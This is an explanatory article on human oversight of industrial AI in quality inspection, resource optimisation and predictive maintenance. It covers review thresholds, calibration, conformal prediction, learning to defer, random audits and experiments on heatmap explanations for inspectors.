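# Human-in-the-loop oversight of industrial AI in quality control, resource optimisation and predictive maintenance

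## What the AI decides in industry, and where a person can step in

Industrial AI is software that uses data about machines, products and orders to make or propose decisions in factories, warehouses, railways and utilities. Some of it learns from past examples, and some searches for the best plan under rules that engineers have written. "Human-in-the-loop oversight" is a loose term for arrangements in which people set targets, check individual cases, change plans, halt the system or supply corrections that it learns from. How much influence the person really has varies a good deal between these arrangements.

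Much of this work concerns three kinds of decision: whether to accept or reject a product (quality control), how to allocate scarce resources such as stock, energy or labour (resource optimisation), and when to repair a machine (predictive maintenance).

### A circuit board, a cold store and a bearing

*Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes the usual path of a printed circuit board. After soldering, an optical inspection machine photographs the board, and software turns the images into measurements, for instance how far a component has shifted or rotated. The machine then classes each soldering spot as defective or sound, based on measurements and acceptable values that a test engineer has set in advance. Flagged boards go to a manual inspection station for an operator to check, and the rest move to the next production step. Other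 systems return a score. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reproduced a Siemens inspection task in which a model used an image of each board to give it a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless), and a worker then approved or rejected the board. Inspection can mistakenly pass a defective product (an escape) or turn away a sound one (a false reject).

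Resource optimisation software produces a plan. An invented example is a cold store that must keep its rooms at −18 °C or colder. The software takes in room temperatures, the weather forecast, the hourly price of electricity and the list of expected deliveries. It predicts how the rooms will warm and cool, and searches for the compressor schedule with the lowest electricity bill. The bill is the objective function, the quantity that an optimiser minimises (or, in other tasks, maximises). The −18 °C limit is a constraint, which the optimiser may not break even to lower the bill. If a kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents at night and 30 cents by day, the plan will chill the rooms well below the limit at night and let them warm gradually by day, saving up to 20 cents on every kilowatt-hour moved from day to night. The compressors then follow the schedule. Stock allocation works the same way. The software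 uses sales forecasts and stock counts to set the number of units for each shop, and lorries then carry them from the warehouse.

The third example is a bearing, the part that lets a shaft turn smoothly. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review, lists the typical inputs as accelerometers, acoustic sensors, thermometers, maintenance records and event logs. The output may be a probability of failure within some period or a remaining useful life, the time a machine will probably run before it needs repair or replacement. *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings* (2026) shows the steps in a small laboratory case. The method first models the machine's vibration while all its parts are healthy. It uses data from that period to set a threshold for a condition indicator, and declares a fault once the indicator exceeds the threshold.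 A second model then estimates the remaining life. The researchers trained it on only two bearings that had run to failure and tested it on a third, with results they call "adequate but conservative". Such data are generally scarce because firms rarely let equipment run until it breaks.

The action that follows is usually an alert that a machine may be failing. Someone must then decide whether to repair it now, at the next planned stop or not yet. Developers are starting to automate more of the work between alert and repair. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) proposes an AI agent that uses structured records of alerts, anomalies, failure codes and work orders for industrial chillers, so that staff can query them without a data scientist's help.

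### Four functions that can be automated separately

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work behind decisions like these into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

In the cold store, machines may gather data, analyse them, decide and act without a person. For the bearing, sensors gather the data and a model analyses them, but a planner decides and a technician acts. For the circuit boards, machines gather and analyse all the data and pass unflagged boards on their own, while a person decides only about flagged boards. The phrase "AI inspection with a human in the loop" can therefore describe quite different divisions of labour at two plants.

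### From objective to action

Before any board is inspected, a person has to decide how to weigh false rejects against missed defects. Pfab and Rothering studied an additional machine-learning model, placed between the optical machine and the manual station, that releases false rejects before they reach the operator. They required it to remove at least 40 per cent of the false rejects from the queue while letting through at most 1 per cent of the truly defective boards. If 10,000 boards are flagged and 100 of them are defective, the model must release at least 3,960 of the 9,900 sound boards and at most one defective board. A person has to choose how much saved labour justifies a missed defect, because no data set contains the answer. *Human in the AI Loop in Production Environments* (Emmanouilidis, Waschull and colleagues, 2021) lists defining priorities and choosing the "costs" of outcomes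 among the human tasks, alongside labelling data and validating recommendations.

A person can next step in when cases are selected for review. The test engineer who sets the acceptable range for a measurement also determines which boards a colleague will have to examine, without seeing those boards. People then judge the individual cases, and each may take more than one person. On the production line in *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023), a first operator labels each flagged pin good or bad, and a second examines the bad ones under a microscope and records either that there is no defect or that repair is impossible. Only the pins labelled bad are checked again, so this arrangement protects against false rejects better than against missed defects.

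A person inspecting a board can only accept or reject it, but the cold store supervisor has more scope to change the AI's plan. Suppose she knows that a lorry with a broken cooling unit will arrive at noon, while the delivery list shows an ordinary load. She has private information, meaning information missing from the algorithm's data, and good reason to start the compressors early. Replacing the AI's output with one's own in this way is called an override.

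Stopping the system is the bluntest intervention, and its effect depends on what takes over. If a supervisor switches off the additional model on the board line, every flagged board goes to the operator as before, and the plant needs only some extra labour. If she switches off the optimiser in the cold store, something else has to control the compressors within minutes.

The operator's verdict is the last point where a person can step in, and it can become a label for the next round of training. A careless verdict on one board may therefore affect how the AI judges later boards.

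Different people step in at these points, so the person who judges a case may well have had no say in how heavily to weigh different errors. *Human in the Data-driven Zero Defect Manufacturing loop* (Arica, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) describes managers who set the aims of quality control, engineers who look for root causes and choose the inspection tools, and operators who act on single results. At Benteler, a maker of car chassis parts, a measuring machine reports the dimensions, and technicians and operators evaluate the report and take corrective action. The roles differ in maintenance, where one case in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) concerns service technicians and data analysts who work with an AI-based outlier detector already in use.

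### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop if a decision takes effect only after they have contributed to it. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. Humans are out of the loop if nobody watches or can intervene.

Writers on AI use "in the loop" far more loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to giving feedback, validating output, making decisions and labelling data. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of industrial systems, reports a narrower usage, in which the system recommends and the operator keeps the authority to evaluate and execute. The strict definitions above follow Baum and Laux (2026), who distinguish the two roles by their causal effect in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. The process produces no output without the person in the loop, while the person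 on the loop can redirect a process that would otherwise continue.

Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on what happens if they do nothing. Suppose the maintenance system drafts an order to replace a bearing. If the order waits for the planner's signature, she is in the loop, and the bearing isn't replaced until she signs. If the order goes out at five o'clock unless she cancels it, she is on the loop, and the repair goes ahead without her. Baum and Laux are right to treat this as a difference in kind, because an overworked planner who never gets to the order produces opposite results in the two cases. Older scales of automation treat it as a small difference in degree, placing the two arrangements on neighbouring steps.

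Baum and Laux also count people as on the loop if they act before or after the system's decisions. One person might review logs weekly and then adjust the system, while another might set limits in advance and revise them based on results. By that definition, few factories leave people out entirely, but neither of them can stop a particular board that is about to ship.

The answer also depends on the decision in question. On the board line, the operator is in the loop for flagged boards but has no part in the decision to pass the others, so she never sees a defect that the optical machine misses. By design, Pfab and Rothering's additional model also removes some flagged boards from her review.

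### A required click without oversight

Being in the loop sounds like the safest arrangement, since nothing happens without a human decision. Baum and Laux argue that it can exist without any oversight at all. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the operation consciously and to intervene so as to reduce the system's risks substantially. Now take a planner who must approve every work order and clicks "approve" on each without reading it. The system cannot proceed without her, so she is in the loop. She catches nothing, so she oversees nothing. A colleague who approves no orders but watches for odd patterns, and has the knowledge and the means to halt the system, may give better protection. (European law on high-risk AI asks for effective oversight of this second sort.)

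One could object that a careful approver does reduce risk, and that most plants would call her work oversight. Baum and Laux allow for this, since the same person can both approve decisions and oversee the system. But they worry that someone whose job is to keep the process moving lacks the distance to criticise it, and they suggest adding an independent reviewer who looks at patterns across many decisions. Their conceptual argument shows that a person can approve decisions without providing oversight, but not how often this happens. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents stop paying attention to what they approve. Much of their evidence on agents comes from software development, so it is plausible but not established that maintenance planners would do the same. There is little field evidence from industry, and *Human-Centricity in Industry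 5.0* concludes that theory about human-in-the-loop systems is well ahead of validation in real plants.

### What automation leaves to people

Preparation is the hard part of that definition, and automation tends to leave operators less prepared. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in process plants. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. The operator then has to step in only for rare, hard cases, and no longer does the routine work that used to provide practice for them.

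Bainbridge gave several reasons why operators may struggle to take over from automation. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator may make the process swing around its target, and may then be unable to tell whether the plant or her own control is at fault. Knowledge that people seldom use also becomes hard to recall. Operators need time to build a sense of the plant's current state, and in manually controlled plants they might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so. A sudden alarm doesn't allow that preparation. Taking over also requires more skill than ordinary operation, because it usually means that something unusual is wrong.

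Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, wrote that people can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing them. If the plant installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator also has no obvious standard for checking its decisions.

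Bainbridge's remedies were a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies. The most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a person, may therefore need the largest investment in training.

The problem affects the three examples unevenly. It applies clearly to the bearing, because a technician who visits machines only after an alert has fewer chances to learn how a healthy one sounds. The board operator judges flagged boards all day and gets plenty of practice, but almost entirely on sound boards. Bainbridge wrote about control systems that follow fixed rules, long before present-day AI. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and cite early findings of fading skill and attention, but they describe the evidence as emerging, and it does not yet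 show how large the effect is on a factory floor.

### Accepting and rejecting the AI's output

A person who judges a case can err by accepting AI output they should have rejected (over-reliance, or automation bias) or by rejecting output they should have accepted (algorithm aversion).

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct acceptance | Algorithm aversion |
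| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

The names of the two errors suggest blind trust and distrust, and Senoner and colleagues describe them that way, but the table records only outcomes. A careful inspector may accept a wrong score because the defect was invisible in the image, and a careless one may reject a wrong score by luck. The two errors can also occur together, as they did in the Siemens experiment among workers who saw only the score.

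Sorting cases into the table requires knowing whether the AI was right, which is sometimes impossible. A defective board that passes inspection may fail a later test, revealing the mistake. But when a technician replaces a bearing early because of an alert, nobody can observe how long it would have run. Unless someone takes the bearing apart and finds damage, nobody learns whether accepting the alert was right.

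How sceptical an inspector should be of the AI depends on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose an AI scores 100 boards as sound, and 95 of them are. One inspector approves all 100 and lets five defective boards escape. Another rejects ten, four of them defective and six sound, which leaves one escape and six false rejects. The second inspector makes seven errors and the first makes five, but the second does the better job if an escape is more than one and a half times as serious as a false reject. Pfab and Rothering treat escapes as much more serious.

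## Choosing which cases go to a person

Most plants want to send only some items to an inspector, because sending every item would gain them little from the AI and sending none would leave nobody to catch its mistakes. They therefore need a rule for when the software accepts or rejects an item by itself and when it leaves the decision to a person. The relative cost of escapes and false rejects determines which items an inspector should see, as well as how sceptical she should be.

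### The reject option

The idea is older than AI in factories. In a study of character-reading machines, Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, correct readings and "rejections", meaning characters the machine left unidentified. In 1970 he worked out the best trade-off between errors and rejections, now known as Chow's rule. Leaving a case undecided is still called the reject option. The term can be confusing in quality control, where rejecting a product usually means turning it away rather than leaving the decision to someone else.

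*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the standard modern set-up, in which an error carries a penalty of 1, a correct answer carries none, and declining to answer carries a fixed penalty c, below one half. If the most likely answer has probability q, giving that answer carries an average penalty of 1 − q. The machine should therefore decline whenever 1 − q is greater than c. With c = 0.1, it answers only when q is at least 90 per cent.

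### A review band from three costs

That version of the rule treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are in a factory. Suppose (the figures are invented) that accepting a defective item costs 500, rejecting a good one costs 20, a review costs 2, and correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability that an item is defective. Accepting it costs 500p on average, and rejecting it costs 20(1 − p). A review by someone who never errs costs 2, whatever p is.

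Review is cheaper than acceptance when 500p is more than 2, or p is above 0.4 per cent. It is cheaper than rejection when 20(1 − p) is more than 2, or p is below 90 per cent. Cases with scores between these limits, the review band, go to a person. Without a reviewer, the plant should accept items up to p = 20/520, or about 3.8 per cent, and reject the rest.

Real inspectors make mistakes. *DVQI* (2023), a vendor's description of its inspection system, cites a Sandia National Laboratories study in which they missed 20 to 30 per cent of defects. Suppose the reviewer misses 20 per cent of defects and rejects 5 per cent of sound items. The expected cost of a review now has three parts:

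- the review itself, 2
- missed defects, 0.2 × 500p = 100p
- false rejects, 0.05 × 20(1 − p) = 1 − p

These add up to 3 + 99p. Review is cheaper than acceptance when 500p > 3 + 99p, which gives 401p > 3 and p > 0.75 per cent. It is cheaper than rejection when 20 − 20p > 3 + 99p, which gives 17 > 119p and p < 14.3 per cent. The band in which review is cheapest has shrunk from 0.4–90 per cent to 0.75–14.3 per cent.

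The upper limit falls so far because the reviewer lets some defects through. Rejecting an item with p = 30 per cent costs 14 on average. Reviewing it costs 32.7, of which 30 comes from defects that the reviewer passes.

What this means for staffing depends on how many items fall at each score. Take an invented line that makes 10,000 items a day:

| Probability of a defect | Items a day | Cheapest choice, perfect reviewer | Cheapest choice, fallible reviewer |
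|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.5% | 600 | Review | Accept |
| 5% | 300 | Review | Review |
| 30% | 60 | Review | Reject |
| 95% | 40 | Reject | Reject |

The perfect reviewer should see 960 items a day, which takes eight hours at 30 seconds an item. The fallible reviewer should see 300, which takes two and a half hours. Most of the difference comes from the 600 items scored at 0.5 per cent, although the lower limit moved by only about a third of a percentage point. The number of reviewers a plant needs therefore depends much more on how many items score close to the lower limit than on the width of the band. Keeping the wide band with the fallible reviewer would cost the plant about 1,700 a day more than using the narrow one.

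Better inspectors should review more items. Training that reduces missed defects widens the band, because more items are then worth showing to a person. If this reviewer missed about 85 per cent of defects, the band would disappear and the plant would do better without reviews.

### Calibration

The derivation treats the AI's score as the true probability of a defect. This assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 5 per cent of the items scored 5 per cent turn out to be defective. A model can rank items well even if its scores are poorly calibrated.

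Suppose the software gives certain items a 0.3 per cent chance of being defective, but the true rate is 2 per cent. It accepts them because 0.3 per cent lies below the band. The plant expects to pay 1.5 for each item but pays 10. A review by the fallible inspector would have cost about 5. The cost calculation was correct, but it used the wrong probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

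More accurate models don't necessarily give more reliable probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the probabilities from neural networks could get worse even as their classification errors fell. It recommended temperature scaling, a simple correction that rescales the model's raw outputs by a single number chosen on data held back from training (*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2021). For a defect score p, this means dividing the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), by that number and converting the result back to a probability. Dividing by 1.5 turns a score of 0.3 per cent into 2.0 per cent. The order of the items and the model's accuracy stay the same, but this item moves from automatic acceptance into the review band.

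Calibration is hardest to check at the lower limit, where it matters most for workload. Among 1,000 items each given a 0.4 per cent chance of being defective, the expected number of defects is four, but chance alone will often produce two or six. The plant also needs to have inspected those items to know how many are defective.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also avoids treating raw scores as reliable, but it produces a list of plausible answers instead of a corrected probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the usual procedure, shown below for 500 inspected items and a tolerated error rate of 1 per cent.

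1. Collect 500 items that the model did not see in training, and establish whether each is sound or defective. These form the calibration set.
2. For each item, take the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and subtract it from 1. A large result means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the 500 results and take the 496th smallest as the threshold. (The position is 501 × 0.99, rounded up.) Suppose it is 0.7.
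4. For each new item, list every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

If the model scores an item as 80 per cent sound and 20 per cent defective, the item gets the single answer "sound" and the software can accept it. If the scores are 60 and 40 per cent, the item gets both "sound" and "defective" as answers and goes to a person. When there are many kinds of defect, a short list of possible answers may be useful in itself. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026) proposes a system for semiconductor wafers that names one defect type when it can, offers two when the uncertainty is between two plausible types, and otherwise refers the wafer to a person.

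The list is guaranteed to contain the correct answer at least 99 per cent of the time, however poor the model, if the new item comes from the same source as the 500 calibration items. The new item's result is then equally likely to take any of 501 places in the sorted order, so the chance that it falls in the first 496 is 496/501, just over 99 per cent. A poor model needs longer lists to meet the guarantee, so more items go to people.

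But the 99 per cent is an average over all items, which is a serious weakness in inspection. On the invented line, the prevalence, or share of defective items, is only 0.83 per cent. Software that gave every item the single answer "sound" would be right more than 99 per cent of the time and would let every defect escape. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) raises this problem for industrial images. Setting a separate threshold for each class fixes it in principle, but rare defects provide too few examples. At a tolerated error rate of 1 per cent, the procedure needs at least 99 inspected defects. With fewer, it has to put "defective" on every list, so the software can't accept anything by itself. The paper's compromise is to control the risk on average over groups of items and give severe defects more weight. Conformal prediction also doesn't account for the cost of an escape,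 so someone still has to choose the tolerated error rate.

The argument about equal places fails when new items differ from the calibration set. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares the assumption that they are alike to a stable process under control, and real processes don't always stay that way. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to about 1,200 batches of a chemical that Merck made over five years. During that time a supplier moved production to another site, and about 30 per cent of the batches reflect the change.

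Coverage can fall far below its target when the data come from a new source. The clearest figures are from medicine. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models of kidney disease with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Four met the target on test data from the original source, but on a small set of patients from elsewhere, coverage for all five fell to between 21 and 25 per cent. These figures cannot be used to estimate how badly a factory model would do, but they show that the guarantee does not protect against a change of source. A plant can reduce the risk by renewing the calibration set. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a company that measures a few parts from each shipment and uses them to predict the quality of the rest.

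### Learning to defer

So far we have assumed that the reviewer has the same error rates for every item. In practice, an inspector may reliably spot scratches but often miss voids inside solder joints. Learning-to-defer methods estimate, for each item, how likely the person and the AI are to be wrong. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats the ordinary reject option as the special case with a single expert and a constant cost. A plant can keep its existing model, because some of the methods reviewed in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) learn only when to hand a fixed model's predictions over to a person.

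For example, two items might each have a 5 per cent chance of being defective. The suspected fault in the first is a scratch, which the reviewer misses 5 per cent of the time. In the second it is an internal void, which she misses 90 per cent of the time. She rejects 5 per cent of sound items of either type. Without her, the cheapest choice for either item is to reject it, at an expected cost of 19. Reviewing the scratch costs 2 + 1.25 + 0.95 = 4.2, so she should review it. Reviewing the void costs 2 + 22.5 + 0.95 = 25.45, so the software should reject the item without her (or send it for an X-ray). A confidence threshold sends her both items because they have the same score.

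Learning to defer requires a record of the reviewer's verdicts on items whose true state the plant later established, with enough items for each kind of defect. The record goes out of date as reviewers tire, improve and leave. A confidence threshold needs only a calibrated score and a rough estimate of the reviewer's average accuracy. Learning to defer probably adds little where reviewers are about equally good at all the common defects. It is more useful when their skill differs a lot between defects and the plant can measure the difference.

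### Too few reviewers

The review band contains the items worth reviewing, which may be more than the staff can handle. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that limits on people apply to each day or shift, and that balancing the workload over a month is a different problem. For example, a team with enough hours for 6,600 reviews a month can't do 900 in one day.

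If capacity is short, the plant should drop the reviews that save least. For the fallible reviewer, a review saves about 1 at p = 1 per cent, about 12 at 3.8 per cent and about 5 at 10 per cent. The saving is largest where accepting and rejecting without review have the closest expected costs. The plant can add a charge to the cost of each review and raise it until the number of reviews fits the capacity. A charge of 5 makes the cost of a review 8 + 99p and narrows the review band to values of p between 2.0 and 10.1 per cent.

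Deferred cases also have to wait for a reviewer. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, which deals with language models rather than factories, a deferred case joins a queue, and the penalty for deferring another depends on how long the queue already is. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random review times, suppose a reviewer can handle 60 items an hour. Waiting and review together take an average of 5 minutes per item if 48 arrive per hour, and 20 minutes if 57 arrive. Products will therefore pile up at a review station staffed so that nobody is ever idle.

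Somebody also has to decide what happens to items that no reviewer reaches. On cost alone, the software should accept an item if its probability of being defective is below 3.8 per cent and reject it if the probability is higher. But if unreviewed items ship automatically after a time limit, the reviewer is no longer in the loop for them.

### Tests on benchmarks and on industrial data

The practical benefit of selective review is less clear than the theory. In *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026) had a model abstain when its estimated lack of knowledge exceeded a threshold. Abstaining on 9 per cent of decisions reduced the risk by up to 63 per cent. That is a large reduction for so few abstentions, but it is a best case on synthetic benchmarks.

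Any return also depends on where the threshold lies, and a round number such as 90 per cent takes no account of what different errors cost. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) proposes a system for surface defects that combines classification with visual explanations for operators and decision support based on the model's confidence. Suppose (the figures are invented) that such a system referred every item with confidence below 90 per cent, and that this sent 200 of 250 items to a person to catch two errors. At the costs used earlier, the reviews would come to 400, which is less than the cost of a single escape but far more than that of two false rejects. The reviews would therefore be worthwhile if either error were an escape, but not if both were false rejects.

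Real products are harder to study because defects are scarce. In *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026) studied printing defects on Philips electric shavers. They had so few images that they generated artificial ones for training. With three kinds of defect, their better model classified 20 of the 24 real test images correctly, but its confidence and its accuracy differed by about 25 percentage points on average. On an easier task with two kinds of defect, the uncertainty measure meant to trigger a review was zero for the same type of model. The researchers attribute this to the estimation method and the small test set, and they don't conclude that the model had nothing left to learn. They call the work preliminary and have yet to test the complete inspection line.

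The largest body of evidence from real use comes from a laboratory, CERN. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya, 2023) describes a system there that selects microscope images of silicon sensors for an inspector to check. Of 5,030 images taken after the system went into use, 85 per cent needed no human inspection. The system missed 12 images with a scratch, stain, dust particle or other anomaly, or 2.5 per cent of all anomalous images. About four in ten of the images it selected were normal, which the team accepted in order to miss few anomalies.

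The circuit-board data that Pfab and Rothering used are much less reassuring. Two of their models met the targets on average (at least 40 per cent of false rejects removed, at most 1 per cent of defective boards let through) when the test boards came from the same period as the training boards. Pfab and Rothering then ran both models on five successive groups of later boards. From the first group onwards, the models let through between 5 and 15 per cent of defective boards. They still removed about 40 to 78 per cent of the false rejects, so a manager could not have detected the problem from the inspectors' workload alone.

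All these trials choose cases by the AI's score or uncertainty. None models the reviewer's errors, so the argument for learning to defer in factories rests on theory and work in other fields.

### Confident errors and random audits

Every method described here relies on the AI to pick out the cases in which it may be wrong. If the AI gives a defective item a very low score, the item falls below the band and no person sees it. In the Philips design, a first model accepts any shaver that looks normal enough, and only the others reach the classifier that can refer them for human review. The classifier can't catch a defect that the first model has already passed, however well it estimates its own uncertainty.

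A partial remedy is a separate check for unfamiliar items. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where similar items have had different outcomes or the model is too simple, from novelty, where an item is unlike anything in the training data. A filter placed before the model can hold back novel items whatever score the model would have given them. Two of the 12 CERN misses involved new kinds of anomaly, but the other ten were light scratches and small dust particles, which a novelty filter would be unlikely to stop.

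To find out how many confident errors there are, the plant has to inspect a random sample of accepted items. Pfab and Rothering explain that a plant can easily lose this information, because their system is meant to avoid manual checks, which produced the labels needed to tell whether it still works. They therefore suggest random sampling. At CERN, the inspector sees the selected images mixed with 10 per cent of those that the system judged normal. The mixing is also meant to stop inspectors from confirming every selected image, which Grönroos and colleagues expected they would tend to do if they saw no others.

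The required sample is often larger than one would guess. If 400 randomly chosen items contain no defects, the plant can be about 95 per cent confident that the true defect rate is below 3/400, or 0.75 per cent. Below that rate, accepting items costs less than having the fallible inspector review them. Because she overlooks a fifth of defects, she would need to check about 500 items and find no defects to reach the same confidence. The CERN system passed about 4,300 images as normal, so a 10 per cent sample would contain roughly one of the 12 that it missed.

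On the invented line, the software accepts 9,600 items a day, of which about 12 are defective. Auditing 1 per cent of them means 96 extra reviews a day, at a cost of 192, and the fallible inspector would find a defect about once in ten days. If the defect rate among accepted items rose tenfold, she would find about one a day, and the plant would notice within a week. If the rate only doubled, the change could go unnoticed for a month or more. The audit catches hardly any of the escapes, but it lets the plant estimate how common they are, and it supplies the labelled low-score items that calibration and conformal prediction need.

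High-confidence errors can also go unnoticed when the software rejects items automatically. No customer complains about a sound item that was scrapped, so a plant that audits only what it ships will not learn how much good product it throws away.

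## Inspectors who judge products with AI advice

An inspector reviewing an item usually sees the AI's score, and sometimes a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image influenced that score. Either can help or mislead her. The most direct factory evidence comes from the Siemens experiment, whose task an earlier section described.

### The Siemens experiment

Senoner and colleagues ran the experiment in the summer of 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The 56 participants were all the available workers on one shift, and they knew the products well. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, of which 28 (14 per cent) had defects such as a missing or wrong component. With each image, they all saw the AI's score from 0 to 100 and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. The researchers told them that a score below 90 pointed to a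 defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did. Half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap.

The AI had learned only from images of boards without defects. It scored each new board by its similarity to these images, and the heatmap coloured the areas that differed most.

The main results cover 48 workers. The last two rows of the table give average errors per worker, calculated from the published rates. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for defective boards and for sound boards.

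| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards detected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Escapes, out of 28 defective boards | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| False rejects, out of 172 sound boards | 8.3 | 0.7 | 3 |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI that produced it. They missed five defective boards on average, while the AI missed two, so at least three of the boards they wrongly approved had a score below 90. The heatmap group missed about as many defects as the AI and rejected fewer good boards, and 19 of its 26 workers had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI.

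### Only five AI mistakes

The AI detected 26 of the 28 defective boards (92.9 per cent) and missed two. Its balanced accuracy was 95.6 per cent, so it must have correctly passed 2 × 95.6 − 92.9 = 98.3 per cent of the sound boards, which is 169 of 172, and wrongly rejected three. It was therefore wrong about only five of the 200 boards.

Senoner and colleagues report that workers overruled 86.4 per cent of the AI's wrong predictions when they had only the score, and 96.9 per cent when they also had the heatmap. With 22 and 26 workers in the two groups, that is 95 of 110 decisions and 126 of 130. All 240 decisions concern the same five boards, so if the heatmap marked one defect especially clearly, that board alone could account for the whole difference. The result is some evidence of how other workers would treat these five boards, but very little evidence of how workers would treat other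 AI mistakes.

The evidence on correct predictions is much stronger, because there were 195 of them. Workers with only the score wrongly overruled 6.5 per cent of these, or about 13 boards each, compared with 1.4 per cent, or about three boards each, for workers with the heatmap. The heatmap prevented about ten errors of this kind per worker, but only half an error per worker on the boards that the AI got wrong. Its main effect was to reduce algorithm aversion, and there was little over-reliance to correct.

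The results leave out eight of the 56 workers, under rules the researchers had registered in advance. Six ran out of time, five of them in the group without heatmaps. One approved every board, and one heatmap user performed far below the rest of the group. With all eight included, the gain in balanced accuracy was 8.1 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exclusions. But the gain in defect detection fell from 11.0 to 8.6 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers put back only the poor performer. The typical decision took about five seconds in both groups, but that comparison also omits the workers who ran out of time.

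Nobody in Zug inspected the boards without the AI, because the researchers wanted the two groups to be as large as possible, so we can't tell whether the score alone made these workers better or worse than working unaided. An online repeat with 430 lay people did include a group without the AI. Balanced accuracy was 72.4 per cent without the AI, 81.4 per cent with the score and 87.6 per cent with both the score and the heatmap. Both aids helped, but even the best group stayed well below the AI's own 95.6 per cent.

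The repeat also casts some doubt on Senoner and colleagues' explanation that a heatmap lets experts check the AI's reasoning against their own knowledge. The heatmap helped lay people, who had no such knowledge, almost as much as it helped the workers (6.3 points against 7.7). A simpler explanation is that a heatmap shows people where to look. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations because no group received a plain arrow or box.

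### A box around the wrong chocolate bar

If heatmaps work by directing attention, they should do harm when they direct it to the wrong place. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested this with a simulated inspection task. In each of two experiments, thirty people from a university's participant pool looked at images of chocolate moulds, each holding 81 bars, and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. Before each image, they read an AI's verdict. In one half of the experiment, a red box then marked the supposed fault.

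The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves to control every mistake. In 10 per cent of the trials, the mould was faulty and the verdict was correct, but the box surrounded a bar without a fault. The first experiment mixed six kinds of fault. The second used only small fractures, the hardest kind to see, under uniform lighting.

| Case | Experiment 1, errors without and with boxes | Experiment 2, errors without and with boxes |
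|---|---|---|
| Fault present, box on the fault | 19.3% → 5.0% | 32.7% → 1.9% |
| Fault present, box on a sound bar | 17.2% → 27.4% | 29.3% → 54.1% |
| Fault present, AI missed it (no box) | 23.3% → 25.9% | 43.1% → 50.9% |
| No fault, AI reported one | 7.9% → 8.1% | 9.5% → 6.7% |
| No fault, AI reported none (no box) | 1.9% → 1.1% | 2.8% → 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Correctly placed boxes prevented most errors, while misplaced ones made people miss over half of the fractures in the second experiment.

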